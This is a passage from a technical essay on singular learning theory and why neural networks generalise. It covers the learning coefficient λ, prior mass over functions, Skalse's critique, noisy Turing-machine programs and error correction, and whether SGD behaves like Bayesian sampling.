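By the equation, the switch would come at 134 examples with the constant term alone and at about 445 with the difference in λ alone. Both are required to match the measured value. So λ makes a real difference at a modest sample size, but ignoring the constant would move the predicted switch by more than 150 examples. For another pair of polygons, Chen and colleagues calculated a crossing at 380 examples with the constant term and 327 without it.

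They do not rely on the agreement with fewer than about 400 examples, where classifying the settings is less certain and the formula may describe the posterior poorly. The test is also easier than the cases that trouble Skalse and Vaintrob. It has over 30 times as many examples as parameters, and the values of λ for both polygons come from counting free directions. The polygons also differ in loss, so accuracy gives the hexagon an advantage that grows in proportion to n, which limits how far an error in the constant could move the switch. Murfet said it remains open whether the formula is useful for larger models with the amounts of data that language models use.

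### A guarantee for limited data

Redundant parameters can help a network generalise from limited data, and this can be shown without λ. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) studies a learner that draws weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. If a narrow network produced the labels, a typical wide network drawn this way generalises well from far fewer examples than its number of parameters would suggest.

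A short argument shows how learning from limited data is possible. Let p be the prior share of weight settings that agree with the teacher on every input. These settings always fit the data. A setting that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits n examples with probability at most 0.9^n, which is less than e^(−n/10). So such settings make up, on average, at most e^(−n/10)/p of the settings that fit. This bound is small once n is well above 10 × log(1/p).

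Suppose the networks have ten inputs, one output and one hidden layer, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. A teacher with three hidden neurons has 33 weights, and a student with 100 hidden neurons has 1,100. The student copies the teacher if 33 of its weights match the teacher's and the outgoing weights of its other 97 neurons are zero. The remaining 970 weights can take any values. So p is at least 16^(−130), and about 3,650 examples reduce the chance of drawing a bad network to 1%. If all 1,100 weights had to match, the same calculation would give about 30,500 examples.

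This guarantee holds for finite data and does not require the loss to be analytic. It relies on the same redundancy that gives a wide network a low λ when a narrow one produced the data, but here the spare weights increase the prior mass of the teacher's function, which belongs to the constant term. It therefore supports the idea that redundancy favours simple functions, but weakens the case that λ is needed to explain this. It also assumes that a narrow teacher exists, and whether real data come from anything like one is an empirical question.

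### Features that change with the amount of data

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of data affects what trained networks learn. They started from the principle of minimum description length, which is that a learner should choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the model plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The model's length is fixed, but the number of correction bits grows with the number of examples. If a complex feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes worth using beyond 20,000 examples.

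The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The images contained three clues. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise. Its colour was a simple clue that was often right. A watermark at the edge could be very informative, but to use it the network had to learn a whole set of arbitrary patterns.

Marty and colleagues measured the length of a model that used only one clue. They shuffled the other clues, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did. This total is smaller when networks learn a clue quickly, so such a clue counts as simple. They used these lengths to predict the sample size at which a network would switch from one clue to another, and compared the prediction with networks trained on the ordinary images.

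When colour competed with shape, networks relied on colour with little data and switched to shape with more. When shape competed with the watermark, they relied on shape before switching to the watermark. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding patterns to the bank of watermarks delayed the second. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The real switches were gradual because a network can use two clues at once, whereas the theory covered only models that used one.

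This trade-off resembles the one Watanabe describes between a degenerate region and an accurate one, and for an ideal Bayesian learner the two are directly connected. If the excess loss after i examples is λ/i, adding it up over n examples gives about λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy formula. But the measured length also includes the loss from early in training, before the λ/i rule applies. It combines the constant term with the λ term, which Marty and colleagues did not need to separate. Their results show that networks trained on limited data trade simplicity against accuracy, but not that λ is the right measure of simplicity.

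The measure also uses how fast the networks learn, so it does not explain why they learn colour faster than shape. The simpler clue did not always generalise. With little data, a preference for simplicity led networks to rely on colour, which failed when its link with the answer changed. In the contest with the watermark, the same preference led them to rely on the digit's shape until they had enough data to learn the watermarks.

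## Does the map from parameters to functions already explain the preference?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse thinks we can explain why networks generalise without mentioning λ. He claims that randomly drawn weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and that training behaves roughly like drawing weights at random until a draw fits the data. If both claims are true, training will usually reach a simple function, even though many complex functions also fit the data.

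Skalse worked on this account with Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chris Mingard and Ard Louis. The claim about training needs separate evidence. If it is true, what a network learns depends on P(f), the prior mass of each function. In a small enough network, we can measure P(f) by counting.

### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions in a small network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. We can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, with one digit for each possible input, and the network can produce almost all of the 2^128 strings. For their largest count, they drew ten billion settings of the weights.

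Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore has a prior probability of about 1%, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of these. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed how probability fell with rank.

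No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used several substitutes. The table shows the result of applying each one to a very simple function, which copies one of its seven inputs and ignores the rest.

| Measure | What it counts | Score of the copying function |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | New patterns that a compression algorithm meets as it reads the string | Low |
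| Expression size | Operations in a shortened logical formula for the function | Lowest possible |
| Sensitivity | How often flipping an input changes the output | One flip in seven |
| Critical sample ratio | Share of inputs where at least one flip changes the output | 100%, the highest possible |
| Entropy | How evenly the string divides into zeros and ones | Highest possible |

All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the other measures gave similar results. But a function can score high on one of these measures without being complex, as the copying function shows.

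For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on the critical sample ratio. They used convolutional networks with random weights to label 1,000 images from CIFAR10, and estimated the probability of each set of labels. The more probable sets had lower ratios. So random networks tend to give an image the same label after a small change, but this doesn't show that a short program could produce their labels.

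### A guarantee from prior mass

Prior mass also gives a guarantee for limited data. As before, let P(U) be the total prior mass of the functions that fit the training data. Suppose a learner picks one of these functions at random, in proportion to prior mass. With m training examples, its average error ε then satisfies

−log(1 − ε) ≤ [log(1/P(U)) + log(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated this bound for convolutional networks with 10,000 training images. They merged the ten classes into two, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

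| Images | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Clothing | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bound for digits implies that the correct labels have a prior mass of about 10^−620. If all labellings were equally likely, their mass would be 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. The network's prior therefore gives the correct labels about 10^2,390 times as much mass as a uniform prior would. We can calculate this bound without knowing λ.

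The bound depends on how widely the weights vary under the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights of trained networks and found variances about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the smaller variances, the bounds rose above 50% and guaranteed nothing. The researchers suggest that training may favour good solutions more strongly than drawing weights at random does.

### Weakening the bias

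Even if networks favour simple functions, they might generalise because of some other property. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the bias in networks with the same seven inputs and ten layers of tanh neurons. Such a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs when its random weights are small, but large weights make it chaotic, so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Raising σ_w, which sets the spread of the weights, from 1 to 8 weakened the bias towards simple functions in the tanh networks but made almost no difference in ReLU networks.

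Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. The networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

The networks with σ_w = 8 still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average prior mass, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior mass of about 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total. If prior mass falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions with complexity 100 together get about a trillion times as much as those with complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found nearly equal totals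 at σ_w = 1, but at σ_w = 8 complex functions had most of the prior mass.

They also tried discarding every solution above a chosen level of complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, the learner with no bias made steadily more errors. The error rate of the networks with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

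Raising σ_w also changes where training starts, so the extra errors might have come from the training process instead of the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of training from the prior, as follows:

1. Measure the share of the prior at each level of complexity.
2. At each level, take the five functions closest to the target. For each, calculate (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m random examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.1%.
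3. Multiply the share from step 1 by the average chance from step 2, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

They compared these predictions with 1,000 training runs for each case, using three targets and several sizes of training set. The predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty at each level, instead of five, made little difference. This is good evidence that the prior was responsible in the small network, although the method predicts only the learned function's complexity, not which function it is.

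The evidence from images is weaker. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 images from CIFAR10, and again found that they generalised worse as σ_w increased. For the digits, they also showed that random networks with a larger σ_w computed more complex functions. But these networks were too large for the calculation in step 2, so the starting point of training might explain some of the effect.

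### The coding theorem

Why would random weights give simple functions? The usual answer is the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. A participant in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gave a short version of the argument. To describe a function f, we can first describe the parameter-function map M and then pick out the region of parameter space that computes f. If the region takes up a share P(f) of the space, this second step needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. So

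K(f) ≤ K(M) + log₂(1/P(f)) + constant

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + constant)

If the map has a short description, any function with a large share of the prior must have one too.

The argument uses no facts about neural networks. As the participant pointed out, the bound holds for every simple map, including polynomial models that generalise badly, so it cannot explain why networks generalise better than those models.

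The bound is also only an upper limit, so it makes complex functions rare without requiring simple functions to be common. For example, if a model has 128 yes-or-no parameters and each one is the answer to a different one of the 128 inputs, every function has a prior mass of 2^−128. This model satisfies the bound but has no preference for simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that such arguments do not prove that a map is biased, only what form the bias will take if there is one.

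They add that random draws will usually give functions close to the upper limit. But there could still be many simple functions that almost never come up. The participant called these blind spots and thought the real question was why networks have fewer of them than other models, which Skalse's explanation does not answer. Another participant doubted that polynomials are as bad as Skalse suggested. In many regression tasks, adding terms of higher degree keeps reducing the error on new data even after the polynomial can fit every training point.

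The theorem probably gives no useful bound for the network with seven inputs. We can describe any function of seven inputs in little more than 128 bits by listing its outputs. A program that builds the network and runs it would be longer than that in most programming languages, so K(M) would be larger than K(f) and the bound would allow any probability up to 1. The strong bias in this network is therefore an experimental finding, which the theorem does not imply. The bound becomes useful with more inputs, because the table of outputs doubles in length with each extra input while the description of the network hardly grows. In practice, researchers replace K(f) with a measure such as Lempel–Ziv complexity and use the form 2^(−aK + b), where the constants a and b depend on the map.

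### Erdil's discrete version

Ege Erdil suggests in *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023) that counting settings captures most of what singular learning theory says about generalisation. A computer stores weights with limited precision, so a network has only a finite number of settings. Erdil defines the complexity of a function as the negative logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. With a uniform prior, this is −log P(f). If training reaches a setting with a probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is its loss and β is a constant, then it reaches a function f with a probability proportional to

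e^(−βL(f)) × P(f)

If this kind of complexity is close to program length, the learner approximates Solomonoff induction. The argument needs no algebraic geometry.

A participant in the discussion gave an example where the two theories differ. The model is f(x) = abx, and the correct function is zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 computes that function, so Erdil's complexity is the same for all of them. Singular learning theory distinguishes the setting where a and b are both 0 from the others.

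Erdil replied that his version also singles out the centre of the cross if we treat very small slopes as zero, because more settings then count as zero near the centre than near the arms. He calculated that the centre would account for almost all of these settings, but this overstates its share. By the earlier formula for the cross, the settings with a slope smaller than s fill a share s(1 + log(1/s)) of the square, while the central region, where a and b are both smaller than √s, fills only a share s. If s is 0.0001, the central region contains only about 10% of the settings that count as zero, and this percentage falls as s shrinks.

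Erdil accepts that singular learning theory gives more information about which settings are likely, but he asks why that matters for generalisation if the settings all compute the same function. The participant answers that training usually stops near an optimal setting instead of exactly on it. If a and b are both off by 0.01 at the centre, the slope ab is 0.0001. If a is off by 0.01 when b is 1, the slope is 0.01. So stopping near the centre gives a function closer to the correct one than stopping near the setting where b is 1.

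Erdil also argues that if the finest details of the loss were essential, networks would have generalised worse as engineers began to store weights with fewer digits, which he says has not happened. This argument counts against relying on the limit in which the tolerance goes to zero, but not against degeneracy at coarser scales, which his own method of counting includes.

### The volume around trained networks

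We cannot measure P(f) by counting in a large network, because random draws would never produce the same function twice. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a related quantity, which they call local volume. They consider the region of weight settings that can be reached in a straight line from a trained network without changing its predictions by more than a small amount. In most experiments, this limit is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. The local volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights fall in this region.

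Scherlis and Belrose estimate this volume by choosing random directions and finding how far they can move in each. For a network with d parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of the dth power of this distance. With millions of parameters, a few rare directions in which they can move unusually far determine the average, and an ordinary sample will miss them. The estimate can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduce this error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for that choice. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat a larger estimate as more accurate.

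For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. An ordinary file can store the network with 32 bits per parameter, so the figure is not the length of the network's shortest description. The estimated volume may be too small, or the initial distribution may give very little probability to weights like those of the trained network.

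Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two networks is more useful. They trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR10, and "poisoned" one by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the training data but generalised worse. By the end of training, it had the smaller local volume, even when they measured it on other images. This fits the idea that networks which generalise well occupy more of the prior. But the poisoned network had an extra task, which alone might have made its volume smaller. We would need to compare networks with the same training objective to rule that out.

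Scherlis and Belrose also varied the permitted change in predictions. In both Pythia and the image classifiers, volume shrank about as fast as it would in a model with no degeneracy, where the exponent is half the number of parameters. Taken at face value, this would mean that the poisoned and normal classifiers had the same exponent and differed only in the constant.

However, other researchers' estimates of λ are well below half the number of parameters. Scherlis and Belrose think their result differs because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because their prior limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

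Their method might also miss degeneracy. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, of which 500 contribute w² to the loss and 500 contribute w⁴. Then λ is 500 × 1/2 + 500 × 1/4 = 375. But almost every random direction changes both kinds of parameter, and the w² terms limit how far we can move. The distance is proportional to √ε, where ε is the permitted loss. Its thousandth power is proportional to ε^500, so we would conclude that λ is 500. Choosing flatter directions reduces this problem but may not remove it, so the measured exponent is weak evidence about λ.

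### Is λ superfluous?

Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory can explain generalisation only if we also assume that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and that a low λ goes with simplicity. He thinks both assumptions are probably true. But he says that if the map favours simple functions and training resembles random sampling, we can already explain generalisation without the theory.

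He is right for classification with noiseless labels, because λ is then 0 for every function that fits the data. Mingard and colleagues' predictions also work without λ.

The argument is less convincing when a network's outputs are continuous. If a model's only parameter is the slope of a line, the probability of drawing a slope of exactly 0.5 is zero, so we have to decide how closely a parameter setting must match a function to count as computing it. For a fixed amount of data, we need only the volume at one tolerance, V(1/n). To work out how a learner's preferences change as data accumulate, as in the switch from pentagons to hexagons, we also need λ. Mingard and colleagues say that their methods suit discrete classification and that continuous functions need further research.

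A participant in the discussion told Skalse that his explanation was already very close to the definition of λ, and that if he followed his intuitions carefully, he would arrive at λ or a finite-data version of it connected with the free energy. The finite-data version is the better description because it includes the constant term.

The participant who derived the coding theorem defended singular learning theory in another way, suggesting that a function has a large prior mass because some parameter setting that computes it has few effective parameters. On this view, λ gives the cause of the bias seen in P(f). Furman's view is similar. He explains the bias by the parameter-function map and treats λ as a measure of robustness.

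Degeneracy is a plausible cause of the bias, but λ measures only part of it, because spare weights also raise a function's prior mass through the constant term. The participant also proposed that K(f) is at most a constant multiple of λ, but was unsure how to count the bits. This bound cannot hold in general. In the model a + bx⁴, λ is 1 for every function, but a function has no short program if b has a million random digits.

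Skalse still sees a use for singular learning theory. He thinks it would be hard to study sudden changes in learning from the parameter-function map alone, and he would not be surprised if the theory explained grokking. His own explanation does not specify exactly which kind of complexity networks avoid. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, but nobody had verified this when he wrote.

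Prior mass also cannot rank algorithms that compute the same function. P(f) is the total prior mass of all parameter settings that compute f, so the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition and a complete lookup table both contribute to the same P(f). To compare the two algorithms, we have to look separately at the settings that implement each one, using λ, local volume or some other property of a region of parameter space.

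## Can the theory tell apart two algorithms for the same function?

Prior mass counts the trigonometric algorithm and a complete lookup table as a single solution, but they can have different values of λ, and a Bayesian learner could then prefer one to the other. It is hard to find out which algorithms have a low λ in a neural network, because we rarely know which algorithm a given setting of the weights implements.

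Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study Turing machines instead, where the program is written out in full. They argue that a program's internal structure affects the shape of the loss around it. The construction comes from Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), *Geometry of Program Synthesis*.

### Making programs continuous

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a few internal states. Its program is a list of rules, one for each combination of symbol and state. Each rule specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal machine can run any such program by reading the rules from a separate description tape.

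Ordinary programs are discrete, so there is no loss surface to study. Murfet and Troiani define noisy programs by replacing each entry with a probability distribution over the values it could take. An ordinary program is the case where every distribution puts probability 1 on a single value. With three symbols and two states, there are six rules. Each rule has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the move, so the space of noisy programs has 30 dimensions.

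Each time the universal machine reads an entry, it draws a value from that entry's distribution, independently of earlier draws. If a later step uses the result of an earlier step in several places, the machine recomputes the earlier step for each use, with new draws. This rule comes from linear logic, which tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption, but the model can also be described without linear logic.

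The learner sees inputs together with the state the machine is in after a fixed number of steps, and has to infer the program. Instead of the excess loss K, Murfet and Troiani analyse a simpler function:

H(w) = average over inputs of (probability of a wrong answer)²

Near a program that answers every input correctly, K lies between two constant multiples of H, so K and H give the same λ. The model always gives each answer at least a small probability, which keeps the loss finite. Two correct programs also have exactly the same training loss on every sample, so random variation in the sample can't make one fit better than the other.

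### Harmful errors

An error pattern, or "error syndrome", specifies which reads go wrong and what value each of them returns. Only some patterns change the machine's final answer. For each possible misreading i and each input x, let g_i(x) be the number of reads at which misreading i alone would make the answer wrong. Murfet and Troiani call g_i an influence function.

Suppose misreading i has a small probability w_i at each read. The chance of two errors together is much smaller than the chance of one, so the probability of a wrong answer on x is roughly the sum of w_i g_i(x) over all i. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

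H ≈ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j E[g_i(x) g_j(x)]

The second derivative of H with respect to w_i and w_j is therefore 2E[g_i g_j], twice the average product of the two counts.

To this order, H is flat in a direction (a₁, …, a_d) if Σ a_i g_i(x) = 0 for every input. This can happen because a misreading never does harm on its own, so that its count is always zero, or because the effects of one misreading are a linear combination of the effects of others. The program is nondegenerate, meaning that H curves upwards in every direction, only if each possible misreading affects the answers in a way that the others cannot reproduce.

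Separate control paths also affect the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two classes and then handles each class with its own rules. An error in the rules for one class cannot affect the other class, so if i is a misreading from one set of rules and j is a misreading from the other, the product g_i g_j is zero on every input. The matrix therefore has blocks of zeros for these pairs.

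### A machine that looks for the letter A

Murfet and Troiani work out these counts for a machine that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It starts at the left end in the state "reject". If it reads a B, it moves right, and if it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. They run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely.

Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 are never harmful on their own. For example, what the machine writes over an A does not matter, because the machine has already accepted by then. The table gives the number of harmful reads for the other six.

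| Misreading | A, AB or AA | B | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank in "reject": switch to "accept" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in "reject": remain in "reject" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A in "accept": switch to "reject" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B in "reject": switch to "accept" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B in "reject": stay put | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B in "reject": move left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the misreadings cause errors only on BA, so their rows are multiples of one another and give one curved direction between them. That leaves four curved directions out of 30. Murfet and Troiani find this remarkable, but four is the most this test could have shown for this machine. The number of curved directions cannot exceed the number of inputs, which is six here, and the three strings that begin with A give identical counts, which lowers the limit to four.

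The number of curved directions does not determine λ either. On BA, staying put does twice as much harm as remaining in "reject" after reading the A. Offsetting a small probability of staying put would therefore require a negative probability of remaining in "reject". Murfet and Troiani note that directions with such offsets point outside the space of noisy programs. This holds for any trade-off between harmful misreadings at an ordinary program, because the counts are never negative and so cannot cancel.

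We can use this to bound λ for the machine, in a calculation that the paper does not include:

- For H to be below ε, each of the six harmful misreadings must have a probability of at most about √ε. They contribute 1/2 each, or 3 in total.
- Sixteen misreadings affect only what the machine writes or where it moves under rules that cannot apply in its first step. In the second step, writing and moving come too late to change the answer. These misreadings contribute nothing.
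- The remaining eight do harm only in combination with other errors, so they contribute at most 1/4 each.

λ is therefore between 3 and 5, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters. Counting curved directions alone would have suggested a contribution of 2 from the six harmful misreadings instead of 3.

Clift and colleagues had estimated λ for the same task by sampling, with strings of up to 7, 8, 9 or 10 letters. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations between about 1 and 3.5. They wanted only rough figures, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish one program from another.

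Their sampler also found a second algorithm for detecting the letter A, in which the machine moves left after finding an A instead of staying put. Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines for the single misreading that leaves the machine in "reject" after it reads an A. In both machines, only one of the eight relevant reads is harmful, and only on BA, where the machine reaches the A in its last step. With every other entry held fixed, both have the same curvature and λ = 1/2. The paper does not compare λ for the two machines over all 30 dimensions, so this example does not show that a Bayesian learner would prefer either of them.

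### Error correction

Redundancy gives a clearer case in which λ depends on the algorithm. Suppose a machine's answer depends on one entry, which it misreads with probability w. If it reads the entry once, then H = w² and λ = 1/2. If it reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only when at least two reads fail, which happens with probability about 3w². H is then about 9w⁴, and λ falls to 1/4.

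The general result of Murfet and Troiani concerns a chosen set of k possible misreadings, with all other errors ruled out. If the program still gives the right answer whenever C or fewer of these errors occur, then

λ ≤ k / (2(C + 1))

If a program tolerates C errors, a wrong answer requires at least C + 1, so its probability is at most of order w^(C+1) and H is at most of order w^(2C+2). Without error correction, C = 0 and the upper bound on the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters, as for any model. If the program tolerates one error, the bound is a quarter of the number of parameters. The A-detecting machine has 24 possible misreadings that are each harmless on their own, so the bound for those 24 is 6.

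The other errors must be ruled out because no program can correct every error. If the machine makes a mistake when it writes its final state, no later step can repair it. The bound therefore does not apply to the full space of noisy programs. It is also only an upper bound, so it does not guarantee that adding error correction lowers λ.

Some kinds of redundancy raise it. The table compares three ways of getting the same answer, assuming error-free voting and only one possible wrong value per entry.

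| Method | Entries used | H near the correct program | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one entry once | 1 | w² | 1/2 |
| Read one entry three times and vote | 1 | 9w⁴ | 1/4 |
| Read three copies once each and vote | 3 | (w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)² | 3/4 |

With three copies, each entry contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, but there are three times as many entries. Reading the same entry repeatedly helps more because each read is an independent draw and the program needs no extra copies.

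### Short programs and robust programs

Short programs do tend to have a low λ in this model. If a program never uses a rule, the entries of that rule can take any values. Clift and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the model allows N symbols and M states, and some correct program uses only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states. Then

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) M′N′

With ten symbols and ten states available, the space has 2,000 dimensions. A regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000, but if three symbols and two states are enough for the task, λ is at most 60.

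But the bound counts only the rules in use, while λ also depends on how the program uses them. Murfet points out that if two programs have the same length and fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner can still prefer the one that corrects its errors. By the same reasoning, the learner can prefer a longer program that corrects its errors to a shorter one that does not.

Suppose a short program has 100 entries, each with one possible wrong value, and a single misreading of any entry spoils the answer. Its λ is 50. A longer program runs the same 100 entries three times and takes a majority vote, which requires 20 more entries that the vote does not protect. The original entries now contribute 100 × 1/4 = 25 and the new ones 20 × 1/2 = 10. The longer program therefore uses 120 entries, but its λ is 35, which is 15 lower. Once there is enough data, each doubling of the sample multiplies the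 odds in favour of the longer program by 2^15, or about 33,000.

The constant terms could still favour the short program on a real dataset. If each of the 20 additional entries reduced the longer program's prior volume by a factor of 100, the longer program would overtake the short one at about 460 examples, assuming the formula is accurate for so few. Murfet and Troiani expect such lower-order terms to matter particularly when the task is to infer programs, and they call λ a starting point for the theory.

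Low λ in this model therefore indicates robustness more than brevity. A program has a low λ if there are few places where a single error would make its answer wrong. It can achieve this by leaving most rules unused or by correcting errors as they occur. Error correction makes a program longer and slower, and therefore more complex if simplicity is judged by length or running time.

If a machine used a complete lookup table, with a separate answer for each of the 12,769 pairs in the addition table, and read each answer once, every entry would have its own harmful misreadings, and λ would grow with the number of entries. Each entry matters for only one pair, but this doesn't change λ, because rarity affects the constant term and not the exponent. A program that reused a small set of rules for every pair could have far fewer entries where an error does harm. In this model, the theory can therefore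 favour a general procedure over a lookup table that computes the same function.

### From Turing machines to neural networks

The machine that runs the programs represents each symbol and each state of the simulated program with one of its own symbols. Both lists must therefore be fixed in advance, so the machine is not fully universal. Murfet and Troiani consider this sufficient, because a large enough version can hold any finite set of programs. They also fix the number of steps, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A program that normally stops in time may fail to do so after an error, so λ can depend on how long we let the machine run.

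The shape of the loss also depends on the encoding. In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the loss. They think a program's internal structure depends on how a machine executes it, so it is unreasonable to expect one correct geometry for each program. Some features might stay roughly the same when the machine changes, as Kolmogorov complexity does, but they know of no theory for determining which. Clift and colleagues suggest adding subroutines to the universal machine to change λ and make programs easier to learn. Skalse's objection that simplicity depends on the architecture therefore applies to this model too.

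No theorem extends these results to neural networks. Murfet and Troiani hypothesise that a neural network's posterior can also favour some internal structures over others, even when their predictions are the same. They call this hypothesis structural Bayesianism.

Two differences make the extension uncertain. First, a network's weights can usually move up or down, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. Such cancellation lowers λ in networks but is impossible at an ordinary program in the Turing machine model. Second, a network does not draw a new value each time it uses a weight. Any error in a weight is the same at every use, so repeating a calculation with the same weights gives no protection. Error correction in a network would have to rely on separate components that can stand in for one another. Murfet suggests looking at "backup heads", parts of a transformer that take over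 when other parts are disabled, but he considers it unknown whether training favors error correction at all.

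## Does gradient descent share the preference of Bayesian learning?

Watanabe's theorems describe a learner with an exact Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse does not count this as an objection to the theory, because he thinks gradient descent is quite similar to Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet thinks the two differ more than Skalse does, and Vaintrob thinks the difference matters much more than many people realise.

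### A posterior and a path

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights, however hard the good ones are to find. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps only one setting at a time. It starts from random weights, measures the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeats this with new batches.

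A solution's posterior probability depends on how much prior probability it covers, whereas its probability under SGD depends on how many starting points lead to it. Suppose a model has one weight between 0 and 10. Function A fits the data when the weight is between 0 and 3, function B fits when it is between 8 and 9, and the loss has a peak at 4. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability is 75% for A and 25% for B. But gradient descent from a uniformly random start reaches A only if it starts below 4, so it finds A 40% of the time and B 60%.

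The randomness of the batches could in principle close this gap. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if the noise had the same strength in every direction and at every setting, SGD would behave like a particle jostled by heat and, at the right temperature, sample from the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first moves toward an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the bouncing approximates Bayesian inference.

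Singular models violate the condition on the noise. If moving the weights in some direction changes no prediction, the slope of the loss in that direction is zero on every batch, and so is the noise. Nothing then pushes SGD along such directions, even though they give a degenerate solution its extra posterior probability.

### Counting what SGD finds

Skalse's main evidence comes from a paper he co-wrote. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped each run once the network classified all of them correctly. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each distinct list of answers as a different function. About 10^30 such functions fit the training data.

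They trained the network from a million random starts and compared the results with a million draws from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The average test error was 1.61% for the Bayesian draws and 1.88% for the trained networks. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and the Bayesian posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function was only 10^−30.

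Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. They also tested an idealised theory of gradient descent, which assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs on the digits, so the theory matched real training less closely than the Bayesian posterior.

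This is good evidence that the prior over functions strongly shapes what SGD learns, but a list of 100 answers is a coarse description of a function. Some test images were also much harder than others, and errors on different images were roughly independent, so much of the agreement may arise only because both learners were more likely to misclassify the same images.

The Bayesian posterior was also for an infinitely wide network, which researchers can calculate using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This method predicts outputs without representing any weights, so it cannot show whether SGD and a Bayesian learner would prefer the same algorithm, or whether either prefers a low λ.

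### Training by guessing

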